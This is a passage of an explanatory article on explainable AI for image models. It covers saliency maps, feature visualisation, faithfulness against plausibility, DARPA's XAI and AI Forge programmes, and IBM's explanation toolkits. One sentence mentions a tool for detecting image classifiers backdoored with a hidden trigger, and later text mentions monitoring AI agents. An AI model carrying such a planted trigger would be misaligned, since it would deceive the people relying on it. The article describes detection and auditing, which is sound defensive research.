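# Explainable AI for image models: attribution, feature visualisation and the auditing of models

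## What explainable AI tries to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. The US defence research agency DARPA gave that name to one of its programmes, though the problem goes back at least to the medical expert systems of the 1970s. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of an image and return a score for each possible label, such as "dog" or "keyboard". Photographs are useful for this research because anyone can look at one and judge what would be a good reason for the label. This also makes people quick to accept an explanation that matches their own reasons, whether or not the model works that way.

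### From pixels to a label

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each represented by three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a classifier that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 labels.

Their model is a convolutional network. Its first layer holds 96 filters, each a small grid of weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in all three colours. The network slides every filter across the image two pixels at a time. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so a large sum means this patch of the image resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative sums to zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood and evens out the contrast. This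 leaves 96 maps of 55 by 55 numbers. Each number is an activation, the output of one neuron for this image. A channel is a whole map, meaning one filter's outputs at every position. Researchers use "unit" for either a neuron or a channel.

The second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's maps, and so on up to the fifth. Each layer combines the outputs of the one below, so the patterns get more complicated with each layer. Zeiler and Fergus found units that respond to corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. The last layers take the 9,216 activations at the top as one long list and compute a score for each label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores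 of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 67%, 24% and 9%.

A training program sets the weights automatically. Zeiler and Fergus ran 1.3 million labelled photographs through the network 70 times, which took about 12 days. After each batch of 128 images, the program computed a loss (a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability) and the gradient of that loss, which is how much the loss would change for a very small change in each weight. It then moved all the weights slightly in the direction that lowered the loss.

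Gradients are also useful for explanation, because the same calculation works for pixels. With the weights fixed and the label "dog" chosen, one backward pass through the network gives, for every input number, how much the dog score would change if that number changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) builds two explanation methods on this calculation. However, a gradient covers only tiny changes. The score is a highly non-linear function of the image, so the gradient at a pixel may be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody painted over the whole dog.

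*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced another design, the vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels a side, so a 224-by-224 image gives 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version) and adds a code for the patch's position. One extra list, the class token, starts with no image content. All the lists then pass through 12 to 32 layers, depending on the version. In each layer, a step called self-attention adds to every list a weighted mix of information from all the lists, with weights that depend on the lists' contents. A small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the model computes the label scores from the class token alone.

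An early unit in a convolutional network depends on a small patch in a known part of the image. In a vision transformer, self-attention can bring in information from the opposite corner at the first layer, and the model has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. An activation's position in a transformer is therefore a weaker guide to where in the image it came from, which matters for anyone trying to trace an answer back to the image.

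### Why a rule-based program could explain itself

Image models are usually contrasted with MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of rules that the team had collected from experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory stain) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

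*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037 with the conditions it has already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen) and adds that if the infection did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY displays the rule that uses the family. When the physician uses HOW to ask where the stain result came from, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question. Later a user asks how MYCIN concluded that the organism is *E. coli*. MYCIN lists Rules 021, 084 and 003, with the cumulative certainty rising from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74, and the user's earlier answer, with a certainty of 0.3.

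To produce these replies, MYCIN kept a tree of its goals, the rules it had tried for each, and whether those rules had succeeded, and it translated the relevant branch into English. It used no separate theory of the program. The translation was feasible because the rules used only 60 basic building blocks, each with a template for turning it into words.

Every weight and activation in a convolutional network can be read, but there are too many to follow and they are not labelled. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network produces 290,400 activations for a single photograph. The smallest vision transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 86 million parameters, and the largest has 632 million. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and for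 functions that a company keeps secret. An image classifier is a black box in the first sense even if its owner publishes all its weights.

MYCIN could report what it had computed, but not why its rules were good medicine. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students with the rules and found how little they explained. One rule stops the program from prescribing tetracycline to a child under eight, but nothing in the program states the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN also couldn't give a medical reason for trying one rule before another, because it went through them in numerical order. XAI for image models mostly has the same limited aim of describing the model's computation. A person then has to judge whether that computation makes sense as a way of recognising dogs, for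 example.

### Which pixels, and what does this unit respond to?

Without a readable record, researchers have had to ask narrower questions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) divided the field into two threads, attribution and feature visualisation. Attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for an output. If a model labels a photograph "dog", for example, attribution is used to identify which parts of the photograph produced that label. The result is usually a heat map drawn over the image, called an attribution map or saliency map. Feature visualisation is used to study what some part of the network responds to in general. A computer synthesises an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or class.

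An attribution map is a local explanation: it applies to one image and may not hold for others. Feature visualisation aims to give a global explanation, which describes the network across images. Simonyan and colleagues presented both in a single paper. One method marks the pixels in a given photograph to which a class score is most sensitive. The other generates an image of the class as the network has learned it, independent of any particular photograph.

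These questions can have different answers for the same image. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's test images, of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to the text on the bodywork. But when they covered parts of the picture in turn, the score for the correct label fell most when the wheel was covered. Knowing only what activated that channel would have given the wrong idea of what the classification depended on. An attribution map alone would highlight the wheel but would not show whether the network had used its roundness, the rubber or the road beneath it.

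It can also be hard to describe what a unit responds to. Zeiler and Fergus looked at the image patches that most strongly activated one fifth-layer channel and saw little in common among them, but their visualisation showed that the channel was responding to grass in the background. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert show a unit that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, and they say such cases suggest that single neurons may be the wrong thing to interpret.

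Some researchers combine attribution with feature visualisation. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides (Koop, 2021), reproduces an example from a 2018 article by Olah and colleagues in which a network has to choose between "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat". Feature visualisation produces a picture for each important channel, and several of these channels seem to detect floppy ears. Attribution then measures how much each channel contributed. The channel that most favoured the dog counted 1.22 towards the Labrador and 0.40 against the cat. This explanation is closer to a MYCIN rule than a heat map is, although a person still has to look at the synthetic picture and decide that it shows an ear.

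### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

Both kinds of method give post hoc explanations, which are computed for a trained model without changing it. The alternative is an interpretable model, built so that its own computation can serve as the explanation.

Rudin argues for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. A post hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, she says, because it would then equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. She also criticises saliency maps, which show where the evidence lies in an image but not what the network does with it. She prints two maps for the same photograph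 of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

A short list of rules is much less promising for images, because a single pixel value means nothing on its own, unlike a person's age or number of past crimes. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but holds that designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to check. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the central mechanism in transformers, before later work cast doubt on whether attention weights reflect the model's reasoning.

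### A convincing explanation can be wrong

Jacovi and Goldberg's larger contribution is to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which papers often conflate. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise boats, and most of its boat photographs come from one agency that prints a small watermark in the corner. The watermark is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. The network learns to rely on it almost entirely. An engineer then runs an attribution method that, unknown to her, mostly highlights strong outlines. On a photograph of a yacht, the heat map highlights the hull and mast but not the corner, so she concludes that the model recognises boats.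 Cropping out the corner would have lowered the probability of "boat" from 95% to 10%, while painting out the yacht would hardly have changed it. Her heat map is plausible but unfaithful, and because she trusted it, she missed the kind of fault she was looking for.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judges cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, since if they already understood the model they would not need one. The judges instead rate plausibility, which, as *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes, depends on each user's knowledge and biases. Measuring whether people work better with an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon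 learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about how the model produces them. Rudin gives the example of a re-arrest predictor explained by a simpler model that bases its forecasts on race. Because race correlates with age and criminal history, the simpler model could match most of the original's predictions even though the original never used race.

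Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. That standard seems right, but it is hard to apply because no one has the true explanation to compare with. Researchers use indirect tests instead, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

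### What the explanations are for

How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, and methods for image models can be judged by three purposes: auditing, design improvement and public understanding. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of the MYCIN team's work, gives a similar list of reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Early on, Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, added a command that displayed the current rule in program code so that he could find errors. The group then realised that physicians would want the same thing in English. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

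An audit examines a model to find faults and inform decisions about its use. Faithfulness matters most in audits, as the boat example suggests, because a misleading map can lead an auditor to approve a faulty model. An explanation is useful in an audit if it helps the auditor find faults, especially spurious features, that she would otherwise have missed.

Mistaken explanations matter less when the goal is to improve a network's design. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without an understanding of how networks work, building better ones comes down to "trial-and-error", and they used their visualisations to choose changes to an existing network. If an explanation misleads a designer, she finds out when the new network does no better on test images. An auditor often has no such independent check.

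Public understanding covers everyone who is affected by a model's decisions or relies on them but cannot inspect the model. Explanations must be plausible for these people to absorb them, but these readers are also the least able to notice when a plausible explanation is false. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case of all.

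## DARPA's programme: aims, organisation and results

DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), aimed the programme at an "end user" who depends on an AI system's decisions or recommendations and so needs to understand the reasons for them. Examples are an intelligence analyst whose software recommends certain activity for further investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system in future missions. Neither is likely to know much about neural networks or to be able to retrain one.

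The aim was for these users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. To find out whether an explanation had produced appropriate trust, a researcher would have to check that people relied on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A general rise in trust would not be enough, because an analyst who accepts every recommendation goes wrong whenever the system does.

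Besides the reasons for single decisions, DARPA wanted users to learn a system's overall strengths and weaknesses, get a sense of how it would behave in future and perhaps find out how to correct its mistakes. An attribution map for a single photograph does little of this by itself.

### The trade-off and the three strategies

The programme rested on the assumption that accuracy and explainability trade off against each other, which DARPA called an "inherent tension". Deep learning was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but less accurate. Matt Turek, who took over the programme in 2019, still showed this trade-off as a curve in his July 2021 slides, *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. The chart is labelled "notional", so it illustrates the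 idea rather than measured data.

While the programme was running, Rudin rejected the general assumption that more accurate models are harder to explain, though it was easier to defend for photographs than for her example of predicting re-arrest. DARPA planned to fund methods at many points along this supposed trade-off rather than try to settle whether it existed. Developers who needed high accuracy could then choose a deep network that was somewhat easier to explain, and those who cared more about explanations could choose an interpretable model that was more accurate than the old ones.

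DARPA described three strategies as examples. The first, deep explanation, changes how people build or train a neural network so that it learns features that are easier to explain. Designers can vary the training data, the layers, the loss function and the order of training, among other things. DARPA counted Zeiler and Fergus's visualisations as a small early step in this direction, along with work that tied named concepts to parts of a network. It also suggested training a second network to write explanations, much as captioning networks write captions, without working out what the first network's features mean. The danger is that the second network learns to write plausible explanations that are unfaithful to the first network.

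In the second strategy, interpretable models, researchers replace the opaque model with one whose structure is easier to read. DARPA's examples included Bayesian Rule Lists, a method Rudin had helped develop for learning a compact set of rules, and models that represent causes and effects. DARPA wanted to fund such methods even if their accuracy fell short.

The third strategy, model induction, treats a finished model as a black box. A researcher feeds it inputs and uses the outputs to infer an approximate model that people can read. DARPA's example was LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had published that year. Because model induction needs no access to the weights, it can be applied to almost any model, but it is also open to Rudin's objection that an approximation can predict well and still give the wrong reasons. DARPA also proposed richer versions that would use "story generation"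 to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, though it did not say, in describing this option, that the explanations should be true of the model.

Only model induction is post hoc by definition. Deep explanation includes both changes to a network's training and methods for inspecting a trained network, so it cannot be classed simply as either post hoc explanation or interpretable modelling.

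DARPA asked each development team to build an explanation interface along with a better model. The interface was to include a dialogue in which the user could question an explanation further, as physicians had done with MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands. DARPA pointed to an earlier interface by Kulesza and colleagues, which explained a very simple text classifier, and wanted the same for much more complicated systems. It also wanted psychologists to turn theories of explanation into a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be.

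### Eleven teams and a change of plan

Work on the programme began in May 2017. DARPA chose eleven teams to develop explainable systems and one to study the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *Applied AI Letters*) is a retrospective on the programme.

The original timetable had two phases. For the first 18 months, developers would demonstrate their methods on test problems of their own choosing. For the next 30 months, they would all work on common problems set by the government evaluator. The problems would be of two kinds. In data analytics, a system would classify events of interest in a mixture of media, as an intelligence analyst might need. In autonomy, a system would learn to act in a simulation, and its explanations would be for its operator.

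Much of the work that followed concerned image models. Several projects produced saliency maps, and others used network dissection, which matches units inside a network to concepts people can name. The teams also worked on robot navigation, answering questions about videos, and agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Another approach, Bayesian teaching, selects the examples expected to best teach a user why a model gave its answer.

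The programme dropped its common test problems. Gunning and colleagues say it "quickly became clear" that exploring many approaches in many domains would be more valuable. This reasoning has some merit, since a method for explaining a robot's route and a method for explaining a medical image serve different purposes. But DARPA had named the second phase "Comparative Evaluations", and without shared problems there was little to compare. If one team's users did better with a heat map and another team's did better with examples, the difference could have come from the task, the model or the people. The programme therefore could not produce a ranking of explanation methods.

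The psychology team also had to give up part of its assignment. DARPA had asked it to summarise current theories, develop a computational model from them, and test that model against the developers' results. With a working model, a designer could have entered a description of the user, the task and the explanation, and received a forecast of how much the explanation would help. Gunning and colleagues write that building one proved "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models of how explanation works, which were useful for planning experiments but did not forecast results. Researchers therefore have to test each new kind of explanation on people, and Gunning and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard.

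That made the quality of the user studies more important. For the final year, an evaluation team under Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory developed an Explanation Scoring System. Evaluators use it to score the design of a user study, including its task, choice of users, hypothesis, explanation interface, data collection and analysis. A high score means that the study was a sound way to find out whether an explanation helps, not that the explanation did help.

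The programme's idea of its audience changed as well. The 2016 call had concentrated on the end user, but Turek's slides list developers, end users, and policymakers and regulators separately. Developers want fine detail they can use to modify a system. End users want help with a decision, or a justification for one they have made. Regulators need to know whether a system's pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules. Gunning and colleagues similarly give the example of a doctor, who would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board. They conclude that XAI has no universal solution, and that a system able to adjust its explanations to any of these people is well beyond the state of the art.

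### What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, for example in person or on a video call. The other 10,800, or 85%, worked unsupervised on services such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. These totals combine people who did different tasks with different systems, so no single finding is based on all 12,700. It is uncertain how well results from online workers apply to the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind, though some studies recruited specialists, including one with radiologists.

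Turek condenses the findings into a short list. One item is that people preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. This is the least informative item, because people can like explanations that don't help them work, or that mislead them.

Turek reports that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. If anyone can see that a photograph shows a dog, a heat map over the dog's ears doesn't help them identify it. Explanations also helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable for edge cases, which are unusual inputs at the limits of what a system can handle. This is encouraging for auditors, who look for those cases.

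However, interpreting an explanation takes mental effort, and Turek reports that this effort can make people perform worse. Users don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they may have to make the effort every time. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly and a user studies each explanation for 30 seconds, she spends 50 minutes to catch at most five errors. That could be worthwhile for medical scans but not for holiday photographs. Explanations that help with difficult images may therefore do harm if an interface displays them for every image.

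Turek adds that measures can change over time, which is a reason for caution about any study in which people use a system once.

All of these are summaries by the programme's management, best read as what experienced people concluded from many different studies, not as single measured effects. Turek does not match them to particular experiments. The only report he cites beside the list is an evaluation of the first phase, dated May 2019, although the programme held two more major evaluations later. He also gives no effect sizes. "Explanations help when the task is hard", for instance, is a sensible rule for designing the next experiment, but it does not specify how large the benefit is or how hard the task must be.

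The findings also do not show whether the explanations were faithful, because even an unfaithful explanation can help people make better decisions, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example. This matters to an auditor who has to identify the cause of a fault, though it may not matter to an operator who only wants good decisions.

### Taking advice

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on self-driving cars that could take advice. A user states a rule in words, and the car changes its behaviour to follow it. Turek describes this as the mirror image of an explainable system, because the person explains something to the machine. The advice can also supply knowledge about the world that the system failed to learn from its training data. He reports that advice improved the car's safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did.

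This result is more specific than the rest of Turek's list, since it comes from an identifiable line of work on one application. But he gives no figures for the gain in trust, and a result from driving may not apply to someone checking the labels on photographs. The added trust may also not be appropriate, since people might trust a car more simply because it obeys them, even when their advice is bad. The reported gain in safety suggests that the advice was worth taking in this case, but it does not measure whether users knew when to rely on the car.

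Gunning and colleagues call the result "intriguing" and expect users to prefer systems they can quickly correct. That seems plausible, since an explanation on its own only helps users notice a mistake, and one of the original aims was to let them correct it. An analyst who sees that her classifier relies on a watermark would presumably want a way to make it ignore the watermark.

### Accuracy, software and the programme's verdict on itself

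Gunning and colleagues also report evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, which weakens the programme's starting assumption. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it extra supervision, for example through an additional loss term, which pushes it towards better representations of the world. In the boat example, a classifier that also had to learn where the boat was would be less free to rely on the corner of the picture. Explanations can also be useful after training. Turek's example is Guided Zoom, which uses the evidence behind an image classifier's first answer to correct some of its mistakes.

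Such cases show that explainability does not always reduce accuracy, but they do not establish that it can usually be achieved without a loss of accuracy. Gunning and colleagues present the finding as grounds for hope, while accepting that researchers still have to work out when explainable methods perform better.

The most tangible product is the XAI Toolkit, a public collection of the programme's code, papers, reports and lessons learned. DARPA had planned from the start for the developers to contribute prototype software to an open-source collection. The toolkit is intended for people who deploy AI and need to check its performance under real conditions, so it suits developers and auditors better than the end user described in the 2016 call. One tool from the programme, for instance, helps people identify classifiers that an attacker has poisoned with a hidden trigger.

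Gunning and colleagues conclude that the programme was a catalyst for XAI research and gave the field a foundation. They are hardly neutral, since Gunning created the programme, Turek succeeded him, Vorm led the evaluation, and Yunyan Wang supported DARPA as a contractor. Their account of what went wrong, including an abandoned computational model and discarded test problems, is easier to accept than their praise because they had little reason to invent it. They also concede that, after four years and 12,700 participants, much more work is needed on measuring whether an explanation is effective.

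### AI Forge and the demand for causes

DARPA returned to the subject in June 2026 with a programme it developed with the US National Science Foundation. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), lists interpretability as one of three research areas. It uses the term broadly to mean making the behaviour, decisions and impacts of AI systems understandable to people, which includes both post hoc explanations and interpretable models. The goal is "operational interpretability", as opposed to explanations that work in routine settings.

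The accompanying research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge* report, says that many existing methods provide only "correlational insight", such as "this feature mattered". DARPA wants testable causal claims about which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress. Operators should be able to use these claims to predict, explain and audit what a model does.

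For the boat classifier, a heat map that highlights the corner of a photograph suggests that something there mattered. A causal claim would be that one particular channel detects the agency's watermark, and that switching that channel off will reduce the probability of "boat" from 95% to 10%. An auditor can test this by switching the channel off. If the probability stays at 95%, the claim is false.

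DARPA's criticism that older methods are correlational covers "many" of them, not all. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, intervened on the image by covering the wheel of a car, and measured the fall in the score. The criticism still applies to what such experiments leave out, because changing pixels does not show which part of the network produced the effect, or whether that part would do the same with other images.

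DARPA has also become more wary of plausible but unfaithful explanations. In 2016 it invited researchers to rationalise a system's reasoning through story generation. Ten years later, it warns in a funding programme that automated explanations could turn into "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much, and it asks for continuous verification alongside the automation.

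The new agenda extends well beyond image classifiers. Explanations should cover text, audio and other sensor data as well as vision. Of the five interpretability challenges, one concerns failures that develop over long sequences of interactions, and another concerns AI agents that plan, use tools and update their memories. An agent's operator needs to know why the agent took a whole series of actions. DARPA also wants monitoring tools that keep verifiable records, so that people can trace a failure to its cause and assign responsibility. The remaining challenges are to automate interpretability and to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research.

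The 2016 programme had a separate psychology team, while the interpretability part of AI Forge puts more weight on diagnosis and accountability. DARPA still wants explanations suited to particular users, but it also insists on rigorous benchmarks that reflect real missions. These benchmarks are close to the common tests that the first programme dropped because its challenges were too varied, and the new challenges are at least as varied.

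DARPA plans to revise the agenda every six months. The second list, on the forum's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has two interpretability challenges instead of five, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability". Identifying causes therefore remains a goal after the first revision. The evaluation of scientific results now belongs to a separate research area.

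AI Forge has no research results yet to compare with those of the earlier programme. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities. Selected teams will get 12-month awards of up to $1.5 million each in the first round, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. The first round had closed to applicants by late August 2026, but the website still listed no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards by early October.

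## What IBM and Harvard set out to do

Researchers at IBM and Harvard University built *Seq2Seq-Vis*, a visual debugger for people who train translation models (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018). Developers have trouble tracing the causes of translation mistakes, though readers spot the mistakes easily. In one widely reported case, a system translated "good morning" as "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest.

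Hendrik Strobelt of IBM told VentureBeat that developers of older translation software could look up the rule behind an error, as if in a phone book, and fix it. MYCIN's developers could do much the same. Neural networks have no such list of rules, and Seq2Seq-Vis was an attempt to give developers another way to find the source of an error.

### Tracing a wrong translation

Sequence-to-sequence models turn one sequence, such as a German sentence, into another, such as its English translation. Some systems that write captions for images use the same design. Strobelt and colleagues divide the process into five stages, and their tool displays each one:

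1. The encoder turns each German word into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words.
2. The decoder does the same for the English words produced so far.
3. Attention compares the decoder's current vector with the vector for each German word. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the products, and a higher total gives that German word more weight.
4. Prediction combines the decoder's vector with the weighted German vectors and gives every English word a probability of coming next.
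5. Beam search extends several partial translations at once and keeps the *K* most likely at each step. When all of them are finished, the one with the highest score wins.

The search is necessary because the most likely next word may not lead to the most likely sentence. Suppose "to" has a probability of 40% and "dark" 38%, but the best way of finishing the sentence has a probability of 50% after "to" and 90% after "dark". The sentence with "dark" is more likely overall, at 34% against 20%, but a search that keeps only one candidate will already have dropped it.

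The paper's main example is a German sentence meaning "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The model translates it as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets", leaving out *dunkel* ("dark"). A developer checks the stages in order.

The tool holds the model's vectors for 50,000 training sentences and lists the twenty closest to the vector for *dunkel*. Most belong to similar uses of the word, so the encoder seems to have worked. The decoder's vectors at "gets" and "streets" have neighbours that lead to "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so the decoder also looks sound. A thick line on the attention display connects the position after "gets" to *dunkel*, which means the right German word had a lot of weight.

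At the prediction stage, the model ranks "to" slightly above "dark". Beam search is meant to handle near ties like this, but "dark" never appears in the search tree. Strobelt and colleagues conclude that the search was too narrow. The developer then clicks on "dark" to force the model to use it at that point, and the rest of the translation comes out correctly.

This experiment is better evidence than the displays alone, because the developer changes something and observes the result. However, forcing the word would fix either a prediction error or a search error, so the experiment can't show which one occurred. To find out, she would have to raise *K* without forcing the word. Strobelt and colleagues say a larger *K* would probably have worked, but they don't report trying it. In a shorter workshop paper, *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (2018), they group both kinds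 of fault under "decoding errors", and the experiment supports only that broader diagnosis.

Strobelt and colleagues also used the tool on a model that rewrites dates in a standard format. This is a useful check because anyone can work out which letters distinguish "March" from "May". The attention display highlighted "r" and "c" in "March" and "y" in "May".

The IBM and Harvard researchers did not run a controlled study of whether the tool helps developers find more faults or find them faster. Experts in machine learning and visualisation tried out prototypes at regular meetings. Two months after release, the project had more than 5,500 page views and 156 stars on GitHub, which show interest in the tool but don't measure its benefit. The tool also needs the training data and access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor or a customer usually couldn't use it.

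### IBM's toolkit for different audiences

IBM made AI Explainability 360 (AIX360), a free software toolkit, for those other people. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) argue in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that researchers lack a precise definition of an explanation because different people need different kinds.

Their example is a bank that uses a complicated model to assess loan applications. A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve Alice's loan, so a method called ProtoDash finds similar applicants whose loans the bank approved. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know what he could change. For him, the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) looks for small changes that would alter the decision. A bank executive wants to know whether the model is generally reasonable, so ProfWeight produces a simpler model that the executive can read. It uses the complicated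 model to reweight the training examples, then trains the simpler model on them.

Arya and colleagues arranged the types of explanation in a decision tree to help people choose among them. A user decides whether she wants a fixed explanation or one that can answer follow-up questions, whether to explain the data or the model, and whether to explain one prediction or the model as a whole. She also chooses between a readable model and a post hoc explanation and, further down the tree, picks a form such as important features or similar examples.

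Bob needs a fixed, post hoc explanation of one prediction, based on features. A heat map over a photograph belongs in the same place on the tree, with pixels as the features. Pictures of what a network's layers respond to belong on the branch for explanations of the whole model. The toolkit concentrated on fixed explanations, so it lacked the dialogue that MYCIN had and DARPA wanted.

AIX360 started with eight explanation methods, some of them for images, and two metrics. The faithfulness metric replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, such as black in a greyscale image, and records the probability of the original label. It then computes

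φ = −ρ(θ, *p*)

where θ is the list of importance scores from the explanation, *p* is the list of recorded probabilities, and ρ is the correlation between them. The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is better.

In the boat example, suppose the engineer's heat map gives the hull an importance of 3, the mast 2 and the watermarked corner 1. The probability of "boat" is 94% with the hull blacked out, 95% with the mast blacked out and 10% with the corner blacked out. Her map scores −0.86, whereas a map that gave the corner 3, the hull 2 and the mast 1 would score 0.87, so she would have seen from her score that something was wrong. But if the agency had printed its watermark in two corners, blacking out either one alone might have changed nothing, and the score could have failed to reveal the problem.

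The monotonicity metric starts from a blank input, restores the features in increasing order of importance, and tests whether the probability rises each time. Arya and colleagues call both metrics proxies and consider human evaluation the gold standard.

Two years later, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) reported in *AI Explainability 360* how organisations had used the toolkit. A chip manufacturer wanted a small decision tree that its engineers could read, and ProfWeight improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then tightened control of some of the factors it identified, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%. This is IBM's best evidence because people acted on the explanation and measured the result. However, there was no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed.

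A corporate IT department used CEM on a model that sorted customer complaints. Its experts judged about 80% of the explanations for misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier method. These ratings measure how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful they were to the model.

IBM also won a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, with a model of only two rules, each with three conditions. It was 72% accurate, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. This supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, at least for data about loan applicants.

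IBM has since applied the same approach to language models. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit with three methods for explaining a response by the text the user supplied. MExGen alters parts of that text, first large ones and then smaller ones, and measures how much the response changes. CELL searches for small changes to a prompt that would produce a different kind of response, such as one that contradicts the original. Token Highlighter uses gradients, as Simonyan and colleagues did for pixels, to find the words that a given response is most sensitive to.

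MExGen and CELL need only a model's text output, so a company's customers can use them without seeing the model's weights. Unlike Strobelt's translation debugger, ICX360, which he also helped develop, does not trace a fault to a stage inside the model.

### Harvard's levels of evidence

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), the Harvard computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and her co-author Been Kim complained that researchers often judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Their scheme for classifying evaluations is still commonly used.

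They begin by asking when people need an explanation. People don't need one from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because such systems have been tested thoroughly in practice. They do need one when the problem, as set, leaves out something that nobody can fully specify. For instance, nobody can list every situation a self-driving car might meet. In the boat example, the loss rewarded correct labels but included nothing about ignoring watermarks. This incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can often measure and allow for.

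Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it. Doctors might make diagnoses with a system's explanations, and the researcher would measure whether they make fewer errors. Explanations written by people provide a baseline.
- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation.
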